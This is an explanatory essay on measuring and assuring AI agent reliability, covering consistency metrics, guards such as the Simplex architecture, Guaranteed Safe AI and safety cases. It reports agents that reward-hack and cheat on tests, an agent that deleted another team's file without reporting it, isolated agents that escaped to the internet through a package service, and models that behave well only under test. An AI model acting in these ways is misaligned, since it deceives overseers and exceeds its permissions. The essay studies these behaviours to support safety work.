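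Evidence about a model's reliability expires when the model is updated, so frequent updates leave little time to collect enough of it. To support its limit of one severe failure in 100,000 decisions, the refund shop would need roughly 300,000 decisions without a severe failure. At 200,000 decisions a month, that takes six weeks. If the shop gets a new model every month, it never collects enough evidence about any one version. It can use results from an earlier version only if it has a reason to think the new one behaves the same way. Companies that measure reliability therefore have a reason to update less often, even when each new model scores higher on average.

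### Four measurements of an agent's behaviour

A company that hasn't yet deployed its agent has no growth curve to consult. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose 12 measurements that developers can make before deployment. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, cars and other safety-critical fields, and grouped the recurring concerns into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

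Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance of the result is p × (1 − p). The variance is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the consistency score:

consistency = 1 − p × (1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

A task that succeeds in 90 percent of runs scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. If the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

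| Success rate on one task | Consistency score | Chance of eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 99.2% |

Two refund agents could both be 60 percent accurate and still be very different to work with. One always handles the same six kinds of request correctly and always fails on the other four, so the shop can give those four to staff. The other has a 60 percent chance of success on every request. The consistency score is 1 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second. Reliable failure scores as high as reliable success, so the score makes sense only alongside accuracy. A task the agent completes 10 percent of the time scores 0.64, the same as one it completes 90 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time,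 and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. If an agent gets 80 percent of requests right, but only 72 percent when customers word them differently, its robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording, technical faults and changes in data format.

Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reported 70 percent confidence on every task and was right 70 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help users choose which tasks to check.

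Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

### What the models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with refunds and booking changes. Each model did each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the random choice of words that normally makes a model's answers vary, but some variation remained because of effects such as rounding and server load. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20 percent of the time and asked the models how confident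 they were in their work.

Reliability had improved only slightly over two years, much less than accuracy had. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

- Consistency was low for all the models. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.
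- Robustness was high against technical faults and changed data formats, but many models still did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Some coped better with a broken tool than with a paraphrase.
- Calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
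- Safety violations had become rarer, and severe ones were uncommon. On τ-bench the most frequent kind was a wrong charge or refund.

The results for one model show why the researchers keep safety out of the overall score, which is the average of the other three dimensions. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3 percent and an overall reliability of 0.81. The agent broke rules in 5.1 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625, between medium and high. Its safety score is 1 − 0.051 × 0.625, or 0.97. Including safety in the average would have raised overall reliability from 0.81 to 0.85 despite these violations. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard limit, so that a good record elsewhere can't compensate for rare but severe harm.

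A reliability of 0.81 combines several scores and doesn't mean that the agent gets 81 percent of its work right. It isn't a failure rate, so multiplying it by exposure doesn't predict the number of failures. The individual scores are more useful to a buyer. GPT-5.2's discrimination score on τ-bench was 0.57, which means that, given one task it completed and one it failed, it would have reported higher confidence on the completed one about 57 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. A shop handling refunds couldn't safely use that confidence to decide which cases staff should see.

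GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, did better. Princeton University's *Agent* page for it lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, with consistency of 0.61 and 0.84. Tests of newer models still find inconsistency, though they differ too much from the Princeton study to show a trend. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports on 53,100 runs by agents based on 12 models. GPT-6 Astra did best, but even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten, and 15.7 percent of attempts involved a safety failure. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The top score was 92.4 percent.

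Models will not necessarily become reliable just by becoming more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but two equally accurate models that still make mistakes can fail in very different ways, and a buyer needs to know how each one fails.

### What a cheating rate measures

An agent can also cheat on a test by satisfying the checks on a task while violating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8 percent,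 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

The rates can be broadly compared because the models faced the same scenarios. The nearly 80-fold gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference, because the uncertainty ranges can be wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

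An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 4 percent could come from an agent that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others. The second agent could be safe or disastrous for a business, depending on how often the business's work resembles that scenario.

The rate also doesn't predict how often the agent would cheat in ordinary use, because that depends on how often real work offers the same temptation as Gray Swan's scenarios. If one in 100 of the refund shop's 200,000 monthly decisions did, an agent with a rate of 0.8 percent would cheat 16 times a month. If only one in 10,000 did, it would cheat about twice a year. The rate doesn't measure how much harm each cheat would do, either.

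Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess using its own ability. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Hoang suggests that the original wording allowed an innocent reading. Clearer instructions worked less consistently in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), in which 22 models attempted a set of cybersecurity tasks. Increasingly strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four of the models cheated more after a warning.

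A failure rate measured on agents working alone may not apply to a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A shop that tested one refund agent and then deployed 50 with a shared record of past cases would be operating outside the conditions in which it measured the rate.

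### Benchmarks, AI judges and missing totals

The main objection to all these scores is that benchmarks differ from real use. Benchmarks can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was higher on the 26 tasks. Predictability was better too, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers wrong, making agents look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues admit that two benchmarks, each with one way of connecting the model to its tools, cover only a small part of what agents do.

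Rabanser and colleagues raise a deeper version of this objection. They argue that the classical definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions, doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, users can ask for almost anything, and the software around an agent keeps changing. They offer their metrics as a first step that can precede a formal theory, much as engineers counted software defects before they had models of reliability growth. Pan and colleagues are more willing to apply the classical methods now, provided that someone states the envelope of conditions in which the agent will operate. The disagreement matters less for a refund agent with four tools and one policy than for a general assistant that can browse the web and run any program. Nobody can list the demands the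 assistant will face, so its past failure rate may be a poor guide to next month's.

Some of the measurements also depend on an AI judge. Rabanser and colleagues used one to find safety violations and call this a limitation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to find cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly reports only the cheating its tool detected and makes no absolute claim about any model. The amount of cheating found can depend heavily on the search method. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of its records for a cybersecurity benchmark, and that another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. In his own test, 37.1 percent of successes involved cheating. The figures cover different models and don't all count the same thing,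 but the gap is too wide for a buyer to accept any of them without asking how the researchers searched for cheating.

False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs. If 10 percent of runs contain violations, it flags 8.9 percent, which is close enough for many purposes. If only 0.1 percent do, it flags 1.1 percent, about 11 times the true rate, and almost all its alarms are false. A judge that is good enough to compare today's models can therefore be useless for showing that a model meets a strict limit. People can check the flagged runs by hand, but that doesn't find the violations the judge missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. This makes the count dependable for the planted loopholes,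 though an agent may find others.

Reports from the field have the opposite weakness. They describe real events but seldom include data on total use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. Nobody verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out, so the severe cases could come from a million tasks or a billion. People are also probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a misnamed file. Pan and colleagues would use such collections to learn how agents fail, not to calculate failure rates.

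Companies that run agents could supply the missing totals more easily than most industries can, because computers can log every action an agent takes, whereas a carmaker has to collect mileage from vehicles on the road. Pan and colleagues want a shared collection of field records that links each failure to its severity, the version of the system and the amount of use. They found none for AI agents, partly because companies keep their data private. Until there is one, they recommend starting with work that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work. The refund agent could begin by drafting decisions for staff to approve. The shop could then calculate its first failure rate from the share of drafts that staff corrected, before the agent had paid out any money by itself.

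## The case for guarding an AI that is not itself trusted

A company may be able to rely on an AI system without knowing how often it makes mistakes, provided that something simpler stops the harmful ones. Hospitals already take the same approach with patients who can press a button to get more morphine from a pump after major surgery. Too much morphine can kill, and nobody can certify that a patient in pain will press the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the pump to introduce a general method for building safe systems out of parts that nobody can verify. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to treat AI as one of those parts.

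### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect engineers to certify a learned model as they certify aircraft software, because nobody understands such a model well enough to rule out faults. They know of no strong method for guaranteeing that a model will do as well on similar cases as it does on its training examples.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast two approaches to safety, using terms from Winther and Fredriksen. "Safe AI" means making the model itself trustworthy, for example through further training. "Safe use of AI" means building the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes don't cause accidents. As AI takes over more of a system, developers tend to rely more on making the model safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is backwards and would rather rest the safety argument on components that engineers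 understand.

Guarding a model is also easier than certifying it. To certify a model, an engineer would have to show that it behaves acceptably in every circumstance it could meet, whereas a guard only has to check whether one proposed action is acceptable in the current circumstances.

How good a guard can be depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum from systems in which AI only perceives to systems in which it does everything:

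| Role of the AI | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives the surroundings, within a conventionally engineered machine | Self-driving car | Conventional software for many actions, though checking perception may take a second AI |
| Serves one specific purpose | Logistics planning | Checks based on the known hazards of that purpose |
| Provides most of the functions, usually through a general language model | Medical advice service | Conventional software for some outputs, more AI for the rest |
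| Does almost any work a person could do at a computer | Agent that writes software and deals with customers | Often no complete check, because "correct" is hard to define |

The case for guards doesn't require the AI to be bad at its work, since even very rare mistakes add up when a system acts often enough. The two researchers describe language models as having no real understanding of the world, which now looks harsh. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program by itself, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks.

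### The Simplex arrangement

Sha calls his method the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler controller, which engineers have verified, is ready to take over. A monitor checks each command from the capable controller before the machine carries it out, and rejects any that might make the machine unstable. It lets the others through, even if nobody can tell whether they are the right commands. The monitor only has to check whether the simpler controller could still recover, so it doesn't need to be able to run the machine well itself.

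The same principle works for software that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but they also have a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then tests whether each item is in the right order relative to the next. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items the check takes 999 comparisons, while a simple method such as bubble sort can need 499,500. The final list is always correct, no matter what does the fast sorting, and Sha points out that even a person could do it.

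The Boeing 777 has two sets of flight control software. The normal controller is new and complex, and handles a wide range of conditions efficiently. The secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. Under Sha's rule, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. The drawback is that the better controller may be unable to use all of its ability. An AI would have to hold back even if it could safely fly closer to the limits than the older software.

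Sha sets three conditions for the arrangement. Faults in the unverified controller must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. The simple controller must always run in time, and it must keep working under every fault the designers assumed could happen. If an AI agent can edit the program that checks it, the arrangement fails the first condition, however good the check is.

### A braking envelope for a driverless shuttle

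Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic. Suppose an AI drives such a shuttle, and a conventional radar measures the distance to anything ahead. A simple controller can only cut the motor and brake to a standstill, which is the shuttle's safe state.

The shuttle needs this much clear track ahead:

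required distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) + margin

The delay is the time before the brakes take hold, and the deceleration is the weakest braking that engineers plan for. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a margin of 2.5 metres, the shuttle needs 5 + 12.5 + 2.5 = 20 metres. At twice the speed it needs 62.5 metres. The combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the formula form the braking envelope.

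The monitor checks ten times a second. It has to calculate where the AI's command would leave the shuttle at the next check, because a shuttle that is inside the envelope now could be outside it a moment later. Suppose a fallen branch lies 21.5 metres ahead and the shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second:

| AI's command | Distance left after 0.1 seconds | Distance required | Monitor's decision |
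|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 20.5 m | 20.0 m | Allow |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.49 m | 20.6 m | Reject and brake |

An engineer can now prove that the shuttle will never hit a stationary object. The shuttle starts inside the envelope. The monitor allows a command only if the shuttle will still be inside the envelope at the next check, and otherwise brakes while there is still room to stop. So the shuttle always has room to stop. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, so it holds whether the AI drives brilliantly, drives badly or has been taken over by an attacker, as long as the AI can't interfere with the monitor or the brakes.

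The proof depends on the assumptions in the formula. On ice, the shuttle's deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared. If it began braking 20 metres from the branch, it would hit it at about 23 km/h. The operating envelope must therefore exclude ice, or the monitor must use the lower figure all winter and make the shuttle drive more slowly. The proof also requires that the radar detects the branch and that nothing comes towards the shuttle.

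Unmanned aircraft can have the same kind of guard. If an aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft already endorses this kind of runtime checking.

### Guards that need AI to see

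A car on a city street is much harder to guard. The guard can still use ordinary physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, but only if it knows where the other road users are, and recognising them usually takes AI. Even a perfectly verified guard can therefore approve a fatal manoeuvre if the AI gives it wrong information about the road.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian its sensors had detected 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to something else and later to a bicycle, so it never determined where she was going. A guard that relied on the same software would have had no predicted path for her to compare with the car's.

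One option is a guard that doesn't use AI to interpret its surroundings. A radar can trigger the brakes without identifying the obstacle, and engineers can verify such a system. But it reacts late and abruptly, and it doesn't cover every danger. In tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, the American Automobile Association found that automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. Another option is a second AI with different sensors or training, though the two might make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the first option may be too crude to accept, and that nobody can give strong assurance for the second.

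They propose combining them in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A power station's control system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system intervenes to keep the running plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops it if those limits fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance, but the limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer.

A car's main AI might take an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency brake would treat the same object as an unknown obstacle and stop the car sharply. A middle safety layer, also based on AI, could notice the unknown obstacle earlier and change lanes. Suppose the main AI creates a dangerous situation once in 100 hours, the middle layer resolves 99 out of 100 such situations, and the emergency brake fails once in 10,000 attempts. If those failures are unrelated, a dangerous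 situation gets past both safeguards once in 100 million hours. Without the middle layer, that would happen once in a million hours, and passengers would go through an emergency stop every 100 hours.

That calculation applies only to dangers the brake can deal with. This last layer may do nothing about a side collision at a junction, in which case the assurance lacks its strongest part.

Narrower guards could cover more of the gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing driving into small, well-defined situations and giving each its own guard. This would make driving easier to guard because each safety claim would be smaller. In dense traffic, a radar could trigger the brakes. On a motorway, cameras that look further ahead could control the speed, using conventional image processing. The car would also need a reliable way to recognise which situation it was in, which they think could be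 simple enough to assure.

### A fixed check for a payment agent

Software is often easier to guard than a car, because a company's records can describe the relevant part of the world exactly. Suppose an AI agent reads suppliers' invoices and proposes payments, but only a separate, conventional program can send money. That program checks each proposal against the company's supplier register and order list. If the account, amount and order number match and the order is unpaid, it sends the money. Otherwise it holds the payment for staff to review.

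| Payment the agent proposes | Result of the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to a registered supplier for an unpaid order | Everything matches | Paid |
| $48,000 for the same order | Amount is too high | Held |
| $4,800 to a new account number from an email | Account isn't in the register | Held |
| $4,800 again after the first payment | Order is already paid | Held |
| $4,800 for goods that arrived broken | Everything matches | Paid, wrongly |

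The check has to use facts that don't come from the agent. If the agent misread an invoice for $4,800 as $48,000 and also entered the amount in the list of orders, the two figures would match and the program would pay. A car has the same problem if its guard relies on the main AI's view of the road. If someone let the agent update the register of suppliers to save time, the third row of the table would change from "held" to "paid".

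The last row shows a different limit. The program enforces only the rules people thought to write, and none covers broken goods. The company could add a rule that a warehouse worker must confirm each delivery, and it would probably discover the need for other rules in the same way. A cap on total daily payments would also limit the cost of errors that the other rules don't cover.

Holding payments also creates work for staff. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 payments a month, of which 100 are wrong. The check holds 95 of the wrong payments, along with 2 percent of the correct ones, perhaps because a supplier changed its bank or charged a little extra for delivery. Staff would then review 293 payments a month, about two-thirds of them correct, and five wrong payments would still go out. Reviewing 293 payments is far less work than checking all 10,000 by hand, but if the company loosened the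 rules to reduce that work further, more wrong payments would get through.

### When there is no safe state

Holding a payment is a safe state only for a limited time, because some payments, such as wages due today, can't wait until the next morning. Machines have similar problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, and calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state after the AI stops driving. Shutting down a nuclear plant can also be complicated and require expert staff.

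Where stopping is impossible, the simple controller has to keep the system running, as the 777's older control laws do by continuing to fly the aircraft. Designers can sometimes create a safe state. If an AI agent moves a hospital's records to a new database, stopping halfway could leave doctors without either version. If the hospital keeps the old database running until the new one has passed its checks, the agent can safely stop at any time.

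These solutions need a simpler method that works well enough in an emergency. A company may be using AI because it has no such method. If an AI defends a computer network against attacks that are too fast and varied for conventional software, switching it off leaves the network undefended. A monitor can detect that the AI is behaving badly but has nothing better to switch to. The operator then has to trust the AI, accept the risk, or not use the AI for that job.

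### Work that nobody can check against a rule

For much of the work that AI agents do, people can recognise a good result but can't define it in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes correctness hard to specify and check. General rules don't solve the problem, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the context. An AI that rewrites an essay may be helping someone write in a second language or helping a student plagiarise, and the text alone might not show which.

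Some complicated work is easy to check. A program can confirm that a delivery schedule never puts one lorry in two places at once, however the AI produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that software tools can often check plans, computer code and designs for physical objects in the same way. The tools can fail on a very original design, though. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator might not be able to handle.

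A guard can also prevent some kinds of harm without judging the quality of the work. No program can tell whether an agent's market report reaches the right conclusion, but a program can stop the agent from sending the report outside the company. This helps if the main danger is a leak, but not if the danger is that managers will believe a bad report and close a factory.

When the harm lies in the content itself, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checks by a different AI or by people, along with ways to recover from mistakes, but they claim only weak or modest assurance for these measures. They have even less confidence in safeguards built into the model, because these depend on the model's own understanding of the situation, which may be wrong. The case for guards is therefore strong where engineers can define the harm and measure it independently, and much weaker for the general agents in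 the last row of their continuum.

### Proof as a guard

Testing a guard covers only the cases someone tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible case, as it did for the shuttle. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to far more capable AI systems, an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. Their co-authors include Jeannette Wing, who asked in 2008 for machines that people could bet their lives on.

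The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. For the shuttle, the world model would contain the braking formula and the track layout, and the specification would forbid collisions.

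The AI can remain a black box. The verifier can examine a whole controller before anyone uses it, or act as a runtime guard that requires a proof for each output before it takes effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics |
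| Specification | The impressions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what someone will do. The verifier would then have to show the system is safe for every behaviour in the range. The shuttle, for instance, takes three seconds to stop from 10 metres per second. If the model assumes people can run in any direction at 5 metres per second, someone could cover 15 metres in that time, so the shuttle would have to slow down whenever anyone was within 15 metres of the track ahead. That would be acceptable on a fenced track,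 but on a busy street the shuttle would hardly move.

Such limits are even harder to set for human psychology. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asks how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology that errs on the side of caution. Physics limits how fast a person can run, but there is no comparable formula for what a persuasive AI could talk someone into doing.

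The world model could also simply be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε (epsilon) at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives the following guarantee for the real world:

probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9 percent after 1,000 steps but only 37 percent after a million. A group of agents performing 500 actions a second would take a million steps in about 33 minutes. The system may well do better than this minimum, but the proof no longer shows that it will. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators approve an AI for a limited period and verify it again before it continues. The operators would also monitor the world for signs that the model is wrong, and switch to the backup if they found any.

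Critics say the world is too complicated to model. Proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, since testing also relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Proponents add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker, because it suggests that the AI could have an accurate model, but not that people could obtain one they understood well enough to audit.

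Bloomfield and Rushby call the whole proposal speculative. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three. It omits the search for hazards, the check that the safety requirements deal with those hazards, and the overall safety case. They consider these the most difficult steps and the most likely to go wrong.

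Aviation supports their view. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software failures behind accidents in modern aircraft came from faults in the requirements, never from a failure to verify that the software met them. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Proving that software meets its requirements doesn't protect against a danger the requirements leave out.

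Still, verification has worked so well in aviation partly because the industry spends a great deal of time and money on it. A company whose AI writes thousands of lines of code an hour can't check them by hand at that pace, so verification may fail much more often than it has in aircraft.

### ARIA's programme and cheaper proofs

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is the Safeguarded AI programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024.

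ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

The programme's methods and goal have since changed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities it had intended to pay for. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

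ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents. Most of this work concerns proofs about ordinary software, a more modest goal than a guarantee for everything an advanced AI might do. It could still produce better guards, because a program that checks payments or confines an agent is also ordinary software.

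Such proofs have worked before. In an earlier DARPA programme, testers repeatedly attacked systems, including a manned helicopter, that contained formally verified components, and those components withstood the attacks. But the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the software. Ammann expects AI to remove much of that effort.

Nobody needs to trust an AI that writes proofs, because a small program can check each step. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. The unverified AI does the difficult work and a simple program checks the result, the same arrangement as in Sha's sorting example. An AI that makes many mistakes can still be useful, because the checker rejects every faulty proof.

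The checker can't determine whether the AI has proved the right thing. Suppose an AI proves that the payment program never pays the same invoice number twice. If a supplier accidentally sends the same bill under two numbers, the program pays both, and the proof is still correct. To prevent this, someone has to realise that one debt can have two invoice numbers and write a specification that covers that case. Ammann accepts, in what is the programme's own assessment, that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases, but its projects have yet to show how much of that work AI can take over.

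A buyer also needs evidence that a proof applies to the software actually running. If a supplier proves one version of the payment program correct and then installs another, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the installed version.

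## The case for establishing that the AI itself is safe

Guards are of little help when no rule can check an AI agent's work. No simple program can tell whether the agent's legal advice is sound, or whether the 10,000 lines of code it wrote overnight contain a hidden weakness. A guard that could judge such work would need roughly the same abilities as the agent, and its owner would then have to explain why anyone should trust the guard. Some people instead want developers to shape the model's own behaviour and show that the resulting model is safe.

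Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective and treat it as one end of a spectrum, though they think trained models are too opaque for strong assurance. A designer's place on the spectrum depends on how much the safety argument relies on, or takes "credit" for, the model's own good behaviour. The argument for a shuttle with a verified brake doesn't rely on it at all. A company that lets an agent read its email, change its software and talk to its customers relies on it a good deal, whether or not anyone writes that down, because no guard covers everything the agent could do wrong.

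Barriers around a model can also fail, as they did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages in an internal service for storing software packages and reached the internet through it. A better barrier might have held, and OpenAI has since built one with three layers. But the company can't keep a model behind that barrier and also sell it to customers who want an agent with internet access.

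### How a safety case works

Anyone who claims that a model is safe can set out the reasons in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The method comes from older industries. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to summarise each patient's records for the doctor who takes over the patient's care. A conventional program could check that the summary lists every recorded allergy, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had left out the one test result that mattered. The hospital therefore has to argue that the agent itself is good enough. Its top claim might be that, on the adult wards, version 7 of the agent will make an error that could cause serious harm in no more than one summary in 10,000.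 Four sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows which errors could cause serious harm | Doctors reviewed past incidents and listed 40 kinds of error | There is a kind of error that nobody listed |
| In tests, such errors occur in no more than one summary in 10,000 | Doctors compared 30,000 test summaries with the full records and found none | The doctors overlooked some errors |
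| The agent makes no more errors on the wards than in tests | Minor errors are equally common in both | The agent behaves differently in rare cases that the comparison missed |
| The wards use the version that the doctors tested, for similar patients | Software logs, and a block on automatic updates | The hospital starts using the agent for children |

Someone also has to argue that the sub-claims are enough. The top claim follows if the hospital has listed the dangerous errors, those errors are rare in tests, they are no more common on the wards, and neither the agent nor the patients have changed. All four conditions are necessary. For example, a low error rate in tests would mean little if the doctors had been looking for the wrong errors.

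Engineers call a doubt in the last column a defeater. The hospital can answer it with more evidence, weaken the claim until the doubt no longer matters, or record it as unresolved. To learn how much the doctors overlook, the hospital could plant 100 known errors among the summaries. If the doctors find 90, the 30,000 clean summaries count as only about 27,000, which supports a limit of one in 9,000 instead of one in 10,000. The hospital could then weaken its claim to match, or check another 3,300 summaries to support the original limit.

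The third row is harder to defend, because more tests of the same kind don't help. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass 300,000 tests as easily as 30,000. The hospital could disguise its tests as ordinary work, but it would still need a reason to think the model couldn't recognise them.

### Certifying a learned component

Aircraft makers already have to justify their software to regulators. With conventional software, they can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They can't do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular number serves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed what it calls learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process.

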